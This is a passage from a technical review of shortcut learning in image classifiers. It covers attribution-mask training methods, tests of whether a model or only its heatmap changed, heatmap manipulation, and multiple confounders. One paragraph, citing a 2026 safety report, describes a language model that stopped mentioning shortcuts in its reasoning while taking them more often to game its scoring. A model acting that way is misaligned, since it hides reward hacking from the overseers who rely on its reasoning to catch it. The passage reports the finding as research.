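| ResNet-101 | 77.6 | 82.4 | 36.5 | 38.8 |

The gain of 38.5 points for ConvNeXt-tiny on the 100% version is large for a method without any annotation, but it did not carry over to the other networks. The ResNet-50 result varied by 9.1 points between runs, and a second variant scored 40.1%, slightly below ordinary training. The gain for ResNet-101 is smaller than the variation between runs. AIM selects among features the network computes, so it may need a network whose features already separate birds from backgrounds well.

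*AIM* proposes that a network limited to a few positions will select the ones that generalise best. On the 100% version, however, the background predicts every training label correctly, so the labels do not favour the bird over the background. The limit on area may favour the bird, because a small mask can hold most of the evidence from a compact bird but only part of the evidence from a forest that spreads across the image.

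If this is the reason, AIM would be less useful against a sticking plaster, which can be as compact as the lesion. The planted confounders in *AIM* are all backgrounds, so its results do not show whether this is true.

The area target is the main human input left in the method, since someone has to judge roughly how much of the image the object fills. On the 95% version, raising the target from 10% to 40% cut the share of attribution on the bird from 84% to 42%. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 92.2% to 90.7%, so the target affected the attribution map much more than the predictions.

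*AIM* describes its masks as showing directly what caused a decision, which is true of positions in the feature map but less so of pixels. Each position in a late stage combines information from a large part of the image, so a position over the bird can still carry information about the water around it. AIM also uses its masks in every prediction, whereas ALIGN's classifier no longer needs its masker after training. The masks add little computation, 2% to 16% for ConvNeXt-tiny.

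### Maps from text prompts

A few words from a person can give the information that ALIGN and AIM lack. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can produce a rough map of where a named thing appears. *Learning to Look* (2025) used such maps to guide the training of small networks on coloured and decoy digits. Yang's honours thesis at Brown University, *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification* (2026), develops the approach and tests it more thoroughly. Yang calls it R4RR, for "right for the right regions".

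For Waterbirds, a person supplies the word "bird" and a list of words for things that commonly appear around birds, such as types of terrain and vegetation. A guiding network built on CLIP turns these words into a map for each image and uses a second image network, DINO, to fill in the object's shape. Training then compares this map with the classifier's class activation map, a close relative of Grad-CAM. Both maps are scaled to sum to 1, and the loss is

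loss = cross-entropy + λ · KL(guiding map ‖ classifier's map)

The guiding network makes its maps once, before classifier training begins, and the finished classifier runs without it. For the 100% version of Waterbirds, the maps take up only 19 megabytes.

On that version, worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 rose from 40.3% to 84.8% and varied by only 1.0 point between runs. AIM reached 52.2% with the same type of network and a nearly identical starting point. On the 95% version, R4RR raised accuracy from 71.2% to 87.1%. Retraining only the last layer, with extra weight on difficult examples, did better there, at 90.4%. But it scored 38.4% on the 100% version, where no training examples contradict the shortcut.

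R4RR also raised accuracy for the worst digit on Decoy MNIST from 0% to 95.8%. On RedMeat, a set of food photographs with noisy training images, accuracy for the worst class rose from 48.0% to 60.9%.

The maps alone do not explain the gain on Waterbirds. Yang gave the same maps to GALS, an older method that penalises input gradients, and it scored 40.9% in the worst group of the 100% version. R4RR still scored 72.6% or 76.2% with the cruder maps from GALS, depending on the version of CLIP. The order of training also mattered. Training on cross-entropy first and adding the map loss later gave 84.8%, using both from the start gave 63.4%, and starting with the map loss alone gave 44.6%.

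These results come from five runs per method, and most methods had the same number of tuning trials, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The absolute scores are optimistic, because Yang chose the Waterbirds settings using validation images in which each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Someone with fully confounded data would not have such images. Yang avoided that problem for Decoy MNIST by reusing the Waterbirds settings, but the list of background words included "corner" and "patch", which describe the confounder.

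The guiding network does not have to be a good classifier, because finding a bird is easier than deciding which kind it is. Without further training, CLIP scored only 43.8% in the worst group of the 100% version. Occasional errors in the maps also did little harm. When Yang inverted 15% of them so that they highlighted the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 84.8% to 84.0%.

Systematic errors are a greater risk. If the guiding network always included the water around a waterbird, the classifier would learn from its maps to use the water. Inverting maps at random does not test for this. Yang acknowledges that a classifier may inherit such errors. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that guiding networks are sensitive to shortcuts in their own training data, and advises removing the most easily identified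 shortcuts from that data first.

### Written descriptions and a model that judges explanations

A prompt such as "bird" is enough when the object has a common name and a clear outline. For medical images, *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) instead uses short descriptions, written by people, of how to recognise each class. A large vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text, applies these descriptions to the classifier's explanation for each image.

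The method starts by selecting the training images on which a trained classifier is most confident, because shortcuts tend to produce confident predictions. In a set of knee X-rays, 56% of the images selected this way had a hospital tag, compared with 25% of images chosen at random.

The next step divides each image according to the classifier's attributions. Koebler and colleagues use DeepLIFT-SHAP, an attribution method that, like expected gradients, satisfies completeness. They keep the positive values and fit several bell-shaped clusters to their positions, giving more weight to pixels with larger attributions. They then assign each pixel to its most likely cluster. A tag that strongly affects the prediction should get its own cluster, even if edges in the image do not separate it neatly.

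A vision-language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, then receives the image, the clusters, the correct label and the class description, and assesses in writing whether each cluster covers something relevant. A second prompt, which includes a few examples judged by people, converts this text into a yes or no for each cluster. The mask has a value of 1 on the irrelevant clusters, and the classifier trains further with the ordinary RRR loss.

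On Decoy MNIST, masks for 256 images gave nearly the same accuracy as exact masks. The medical tests are more informative. In the knee X-ray test, the classifier had to distinguish healthy knees from moderately arthritic ones. Tags appeared on 50% of the healthy knees in the training set but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16 points, with a standard deviation of 6 over seven runs, and overall accuracy did not fall. Discarding images until all groups were the same size raised worst-group accuracy more but substantially lowered overall accuracy.

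For skin lesions, Koebler and colleagues trained on 1,800 images per class. Half of the benign images and ten of the malignant ones had a patch. Patches were equally common in both classes of the test set, so it included malignant lesions with a patch, the group missing from most work on ISIC. Worst-group accuracy again improved significantly without a loss of overall accuracy.

For knee images, the model marked only clusters that contained a tag, because it could not identify which parts of a knee matter. For skin images, it marked every cluster outside the lesion, even those without a patch. The skin masks could therefore also remove shortcuts that nobody has noticed, such as shadows and reflections, but they would harm a classifier that needed information from the surrounding skin.

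The table shows how the choice of model affected the knee results. Verdict accuracy is the share of clusters marked irrelevant that contained part of a tag.

| Model | Verdict accuracy | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 ± 2 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 ± 6 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 ± 9 points |

Better verdicts were associated with larger gains, and newer models should make this step cheaper and more reliable. Yet GPT-4o-mini's verdicts gave more than half the gain of GPT-4o's, even though most of the clusters it marked had no tag. Part of the improvement may come from the extra training or from a general effect of the penalty, so training with arbitrary masks would help measure that part.

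Koebler and colleagues also replaced their clusters with SAM segments. Verdict accuracy stayed at 87%, but the gain was 11 points instead of 16, because SAM often put a tag and part of the knee in the same segment. The standard deviations of 4 and 6 points make the size of this difference uncertain.

Eighteen people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical imaging reviewed the model's output. They agreed with its choice of which clusters were irrelevant in 88% of cases and with its reasoning in 87%. Specialists might be stricter, particularly about which parts of an image matter to a diagnosis.

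People still have to write the class descriptions, judge the examples and choose the number of clusters for the method. The method saves little drawing time when the confounder is already known and easy to see. For example, about 143 of the 256 selected knee X-rays had a tag. At one second to check each image and 7 seconds to draw each box, a person could mask all the tags in about 20 minutes.

It is more useful when nobody knows what the confounder is, because the description only has to cover what should matter. Even that can be difficult. Koebler and colleagues point out that experts often learn to recognise a condition by intuition and may struggle to describe the pattern.

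## Checking whether the model changed or only its explanation

A network trained with masks can produce the heatmap that people want and still rely on the confounder. After training with RRR, for example, the knee X-ray network's gradient maps barely highlighted the hospital tags, but the network still responded to them. To detect this, researchers test the network's behaviour by measuring its accuracy with a randomised confounder and its accuracy on partial inputs, and they test its explanations by measuring plausibility and fidelity.

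### Tests of behaviour

The most direct test is to randomize the confounder in the test images, as in Decoy MNIST, so that a network relying on the confounder loses accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is a stricter version of this test.

A good score does not prove that the network uses the right evidence. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that such tests mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, and that it may have switched to unknown ones. The test also needs images in which the confounder varies independently of the class. ISIC has no images of malignant lesions with a patch, so someone would have to paste patches into them.

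Testing on partial images shows more about which evidence a network can use. The tester keeps only the relevant region of each image, fills the rest with a neutral colour and measures accuracy, then repeats the test with only the confounder. Dembinsky and colleagues subtract the second accuracy from the first to measure the network's preference for the relevant region. A network that scores 60% on objects alone and 90% on confounders alone has a preference of −30 points. If training lowers the scores to 50% and 70%, the preference rises to −20, although the network has become worse at recognising objects. The results should therefore include both accuracies.

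This test doesn't show how the network classifies an image when the object and the patch indicate different classes. A network that classifies well from either one might still rely on the patch. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) checked whether partial-input measures predict the accuracy of image question-answering models on shifted data. Accuracy on the relevant regions alone had a correlation of only 0.33 with accuracy on shifted data, compared with 0.86 for ordinary test accuracy. Adding three partial-input measures to ordinary accuracy did not improve the prediction. The shift was in the mix of questions, so the measures might better predict the effect of a visible confounder.

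### Tests of explanations

Plausibility is how well an attribution map agrees with what a person would mark. Dembinsky and colleagues mainly measure it by the share of attribution on the relevant region:

share = Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ)|aⱼ| / Σⱼ |aⱼ|

A share of 100% is compatible with almost total reliance on the confounder. Suppose the object has a feature x₁, the patch has a feature x₂ that is always 0 or 1, and the network's score is

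f = 3x₂² − 2x₂³ + 0.01 sin(100x₁)

For an image with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the gradient is 1 for the object and 0 for the patch, so all the attribution is on the object. But changing the object moves the score by at most 0.02, while removing the patch moves it by 1.

Fidelity is how well an attribution map reflects what the output in fact depends on. The usual way to measure it is to delete features in order of attribution and watch the prediction. Dembinsky and colleagues use the decaying degradation score (DDS):

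DDS = Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Here n is the number of deletion steps. Mᵢ is 1 if the prediction is unchanged after i steps of deleting the highest-ranked features first, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is defined the same way, but with the lowest-ranked features deleted first. The last factor gives early steps more weight. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02. If the prediction changes at the first step when the highest-ranked features are deleted first, but stays the same for two steps when the lowest-ranked are deleted first, the score is 1.42. Reversing the ranking would give −1.42.

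A deletion test would detect the problem with the network above, because deleting the top-ranked object barely changes its score. By contrast, a heatmap that highlights a patch the network relies on has high fidelity but low plausibility. The score also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels, since a half-grey image may change a network's output for reasons unrelated to the attribution.

### All four tests on one dataset

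In November 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues applied all four tests to the same networks. They placed Fashion-MNIST clothing, randomly resized and rotated, on CIFAR-10 backgrounds and trained networks to name the clothing. The confounder was a coloured square in the upper-left corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. It matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. They also made a dataset without a confounder.

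They compared four additions to the cross-entropy, whose names come from Ying and colleagues:

| Name | What the added loss does |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | trains the network to classify the object on a plain background |
| Uncertainty | trains it to give all classes equal probability when the object is covered |
| Invariance | penalises the share of attribution where the mask is 1 |
| Alignment | rewards similarity between the attribution map and 1 − m |

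The sufficiency and uncertainty methods train the model on masked inputs, while the invariance and alignment methods constrain its input gradients. Dembinsky and colleagues tried each method at five strengths, with five runs per strength, on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer.

Training on masked inputs changed the model's behaviour more than constraining its attributions did, though the constraints had more effect on the attribution maps. With random confounders, sufficiency, which trains on masked inputs, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while the two attribution losses, invariance and alignment, raised it by at most 1.6. The attribution losses raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points on average.

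These averages combine very different results for different confounders. Sufficiency helped most against patches and backgrounds that usually matched the label. Its gains were smaller and less consistent for colour casts, because the cut-out object keeps its tint. The attribution losses were more competitive on colour casts, though their gains were also small. Uncertainty rarely helped. No method made much difference on the set without a confounder. Several gains came with lower accuracy on test images where the confounder still matched the label.

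Tests on partial inputs gave similar results. The ordinary ResNet-18 did better on patches alone than on objects alone at every strength, even when patches matched the label only half of the time. Sufficiency most reliably improved performance on objects relative to patches, but this test favours it because it trains on the same kind of object-only image. The accuracy gain with random confounders is better evidence, since those test images are complete.

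Dembinsky and colleagues measured plausibility with six attribution methods. Invariance and alignment improved it most for input gradients and two methods based on them, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The improvement was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, which covers blocks of the image and records how the score changes, and for LIME and SHAP, which hide random combinations of regions. If the networks had come to depend much more on the object, the three methods that hide parts of the image should have shown this too.

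Fidelity followed no clear pattern. When backgrounds matched the label 95% of the time, the sufficiency loss improved accuracy and reliance on the object, but fidelity fell for all six attribution methods. When patches were equally predictive, a combination of the four losses improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but fidelity fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues think that training shifted the explanation towards the object more than it shifted the network's behaviour. The original maps had highlighted the patch, which the original network used.

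The vision transformer gave broadly similar results for accuracy, reliance and plausibility. Its baseline, trained without any added loss, was already better, so it had less room to improve. Its fidelity started lower and improved more often.

### Why a map can move without the model

Dembinsky and colleagues explain the results with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. Invariance and alignment reward a better map, and a network can improve its map without changing much else. Sufficiency has no attribution term. It removes the patch from some training inputs, so the network has to learn to recognise the object. But the complete images remain in the training set, and the network can still use the patch in those, which may be why the gains were modest.

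Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that for any classifier there is another with the same training, validation and test errors but arbitrarily different explanation maps. For example, a pixel on the object might be black, with value 0, in every image. Adding 100 times this pixel's value to the score changes no prediction, but it gives the pixel a gradient of 100, which makes a gradient of 3 for the patch look negligible.

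This trick would satisfy a loss based on shares of attribution, such as invariance, but not RRR, which penalises the size of the patch's gradient. The cubic score with zero slope at both training values would satisfy both losses. The proof shows only that such classifiers exist, not that ordinary training with a penalty would find one.

Maps can also change while the network stays the same. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for tiny changes to an image that would give it a chosen heatmap. They minimised

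‖map(x′) − target map‖² + γ‖output(x′) − output(x)‖²

where x′ is the altered image and γ sets how strongly the output has to stay the same. In one example, a photograph of a dog got the heatmap of a photograph of a cat. They tried six attribution methods on VGG-16, with 100 images each. The altered images looked almost identical to the originals, every classification stayed the same, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

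Dombrowski and colleagues use curvature to explain how an attribution map can be manipulated while the model's output stays constant. On a hiking map, the steepest direction is always at right angles to the contour line. Where the line bends sharply, a short walk along it changes that direction a lot while the height stays the same. A network's gradient behaves the same way along a surface of constant output, and in ReLU networks these surfaces have sharp bends. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change in the normalised gradient is at most the largest curvature multiplied by the distance moved along the surface. They recommend replacing the ReLUs with a smoother function when computing the attribution map, which largely undid the manipulation.

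This matters even when nobody is attacking the classifier. If a heatmap depends on such small details of an image, a clean map for one X-ray is weak evidence about the next.

Language models can similarly stop mentioning shortcuts in their written reasoning while still taking them to game their scoring. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which training acted directly on the reasoning. Terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

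### X-rays with better maps and no better predictions

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) had already given a similar warning, based on medical images, in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They built two X-ray tasks with a realistic confounder. In one, a network had to detect enlarged hearts in images from two sources. In the training set, 90% of the patients with the condition came from the first source, and in the test set 90% came from the second. The mask marked the edges of the image as irrelevant, because earlier networks had used the shoulders to recognise the source.

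The other task was to detect pneumonia in images taken from the front or the back. Boxes marked the affected parts of the lungs. The link between the view and the disease was again reversed for testing, so a network that relies on the view can have an AUC below 0.5, the value for guessing.

Besides RRR, they tested GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the relevant region. A third method, ActDiff, shuffles the irrelevant pixels and penalises any difference between the network's internal responses to the original and shuffled images. As a control, they trained a network only on shuffled images. Overlap in the table is the area shared by the relevant region and the strongest input gradients, divided by the area that either covers. All figures are averages of ten runs.

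| Training | Hearts, AUC | Hearts, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

On the heart images, GradMask and ActDiff improved both the predictions and the maps, but training only on shuffled images gave the highest AUC without improving the maps. On the pneumonia images, GradMask had the best maps but predicted no better than chance, while ActDiff had the highest AUC but slightly worse maps than ordinary training. Viviano and colleagues conclude that a heatmap is a poor way to tell whether a network will generalise. Maps and predictions did improve together in a synthetic task where the confounder was in a fixed place.

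The masks may explain why results differed between the synthetic and real tasks. A hospital's equipment can affect the contrast of the whole image, and the X-ray view changes how the lungs look. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot remove a confounder inside the relevant region. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against judging a network by its attribution map than against using masks when the confounder lies outside that region.

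RRR may also have performed poorly because of its settings. Viviano and colleagues tried penalty strengths only up to 10, whereas Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, though the right value depends on the data.

Training on altered images reduced performance in one study, an effect that Dembinsky and colleagues did not find. When Viviano and colleagues removed the link between the view and pneumonia, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.76, while training only on shuffled images reached 0.50 and ActDiff reached 0.60. RRR and GradMask both reached 0.75. A network trained without intact lungs around the affected area probably performs poorly on complete X-rays. Sufficiency should be less harmful because it keeps the complete images in training, but an attribution penalty is safer when it is unclear whether a confounder exists.

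### When better maps do go with better predictions

Ying and colleagues argue that plausibility matters only when the explanation has high fidelity. They analysed about four million predictions by models that answer questions about computer-generated scenes, and divided the predictions into three groups by the fidelity of the explanation. In the highest-fidelity group, accuracy rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible explanations to about 90% for the most plausible. In the lowest-fidelity group, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy.

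This would explain how a network can have a good map and poor predictions, but it is a correlation across predictions, so it does not prove that making a map more plausible improves the answer. Across whole models, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14.

Their training results are more favourable to attribution losses than those of Dembinsky and colleagues. Their method, VisFIS, combines the same four losses. The table gives accuracy on test sets with a different mix of questions, where habits such as always giving the most common answer to a type of question work less well. CLEVR-XAI contains the computer-generated scenes, and the other two datasets contain photographs.

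| Dataset | Ordinary | VisFIS | VisFIS with random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | 36.8 | 43.8 | 33.3 |
| GQA | 31.8 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| VQA-HAT | 28.8 | 31.2 | 27.5 |

The random masks are an important control because Shrestha and colleagues had found that older methods for this task improved accuracy just as much with random masks. With VisFIS, random masks lowered accuracy on all three datasets, so the gains came from the human annotations. A stronger model gained less, going from 73.8% to 74.8% on CLEVR-XAI.

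When each was used alone on CLEVR-XAI, alignment added 4.8 points, sufficiency 4.1, invariance 2.1 and uncertainty 1.5. Hiding random parts of the image, which requires no annotations, added 2.3 points, so human masks account for less than half of the gain from sufficiency.

Alignment may have worked better here because the models receive each image as a set of detected objects instead of a grid of pixels, so the loss assigns importance to whole objects. The type of shortcut may also have mattered. A model that answers from the wording of a question doesn't use the image, and a loss that directs it to the right object encourages it to do so. In the clothing task, the network already used the image and had to stop using part of it.

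### The case for attribution penalties

Training with attribution masks can still be defended, because the 2026 evaluation was limited. Its images were synthetic, and its losses constrained only input gradients during training, not other kinds of attribution. The Invariance loss penalises shares of attribution, so it differs slightly from the RRR loss. Dembinsky and colleagues also did not test any of the penalties that apply across a neighbourhood of each training example.

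In the main text, Dembinsky and colleagues choose the strength of each loss by accuracy on the test images with random confounders, although their appendix mentions the validation set. Choosing the best of five strengths on the test images makes every gain look larger, so the true benefit of the attribution losses may be below 1.6 points. On the other hand, the invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the cross-entropy, and the highest strength was only 1. The penalty was then too weak by Ross and colleagues' rule. Dembinsky and colleagues found that even low strengths changed the maps and that higher ones added little, which suggests that the range was wide enough for the maps but does not show that it was wide enough for accuracy.

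The best evidence for attribution penalties comes from tests of the model's behaviour. Training on perturbed inputs together with RRR, and later R4, raised worst-group accuracy on both planted and real confounders. Those results do not depend on what the heatmaps looked like.

Improving the masks may matter as much as improving the penalties. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that attribution losses can be useful when the masks reflect the process that generates the data. They cite Talies and colleagues (2026), who trained networks to locate the tip of a crack in a material and derived the target maps from the physical stress around the tip. Even then, the losses improved performance in some settings and reduced it in others. A person's outline of an object is a less exact guide to what a network should use, because part of the object may be enough to classify it, and its surroundings may also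 be informative.

### More than one confounder

All of these tests can miss a network that has swapped one confounder for another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to study this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each image shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and the task is to tell city cars from country cars. The background and the object each match the label in 95% of the training images, independently, so both match in 90.25% of the images and neither matches in only 0.25%.

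Li and colleagues report that even methods designed to combat shortcuts reduced reliance on one shortcut but in doing so increased reliance on another. Worst-group accuracy can hide this, because it usually reflects only the images in which both the background and the object are misleading. Li and colleagues therefore also measure how much accuracy drops when only the background is misleading and when only the object is.

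Removing a network's reliance on one confounder can make a second do more harm if the first had been offsetting it, even if reliance on the second does not grow. Suppose a network adds up evidence that a lesion is benign. A regular border adds 2, a patch adds 3, and a ruler subtracts 2.5 because rulers are more common beside malignant lesions. A benign lesion with all three scores 2.5, so the network classifies it correctly. If training removes the influence of the patch but leaves the weight on the ruler unchanged, the score falls to −0.5 and the network classifies the lesion as malignant.

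Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves that this additive rule holds in a simplified linear model. In that model, removing one confounder never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy in other groups. Alavi also tested deep networks, using edited images instead of attribution penalties. In a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second confounder, randomising the background during training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising both confounders raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

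Accuracy fell much more when more confounders remained. Alavi added eight confounders to photographs of cats and dogs and randomised four of the eight. In groups where only the other four could mislead the model, accuracy fell by an average of 42 points.

Such confounders also occur without anyone planting them. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and that networks use it to recognise cartons. When they added a similar watermark to all the test images, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Another ResNet-50, trained on images with altered textures to reduce its reliance on texture, lost 17.3 points. But the watermark raised this second network's accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary one, so which network appears to rely more on the watermark depends on the measure.

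Alavi recommends reporting accuracy for every group. If each confounder can either agree with the label or conflict with it, two confounders give four combinations to test, and four give sixteen. The rarest combinations may hardly occur in the original data, so the test set has to be built to include enough of them.
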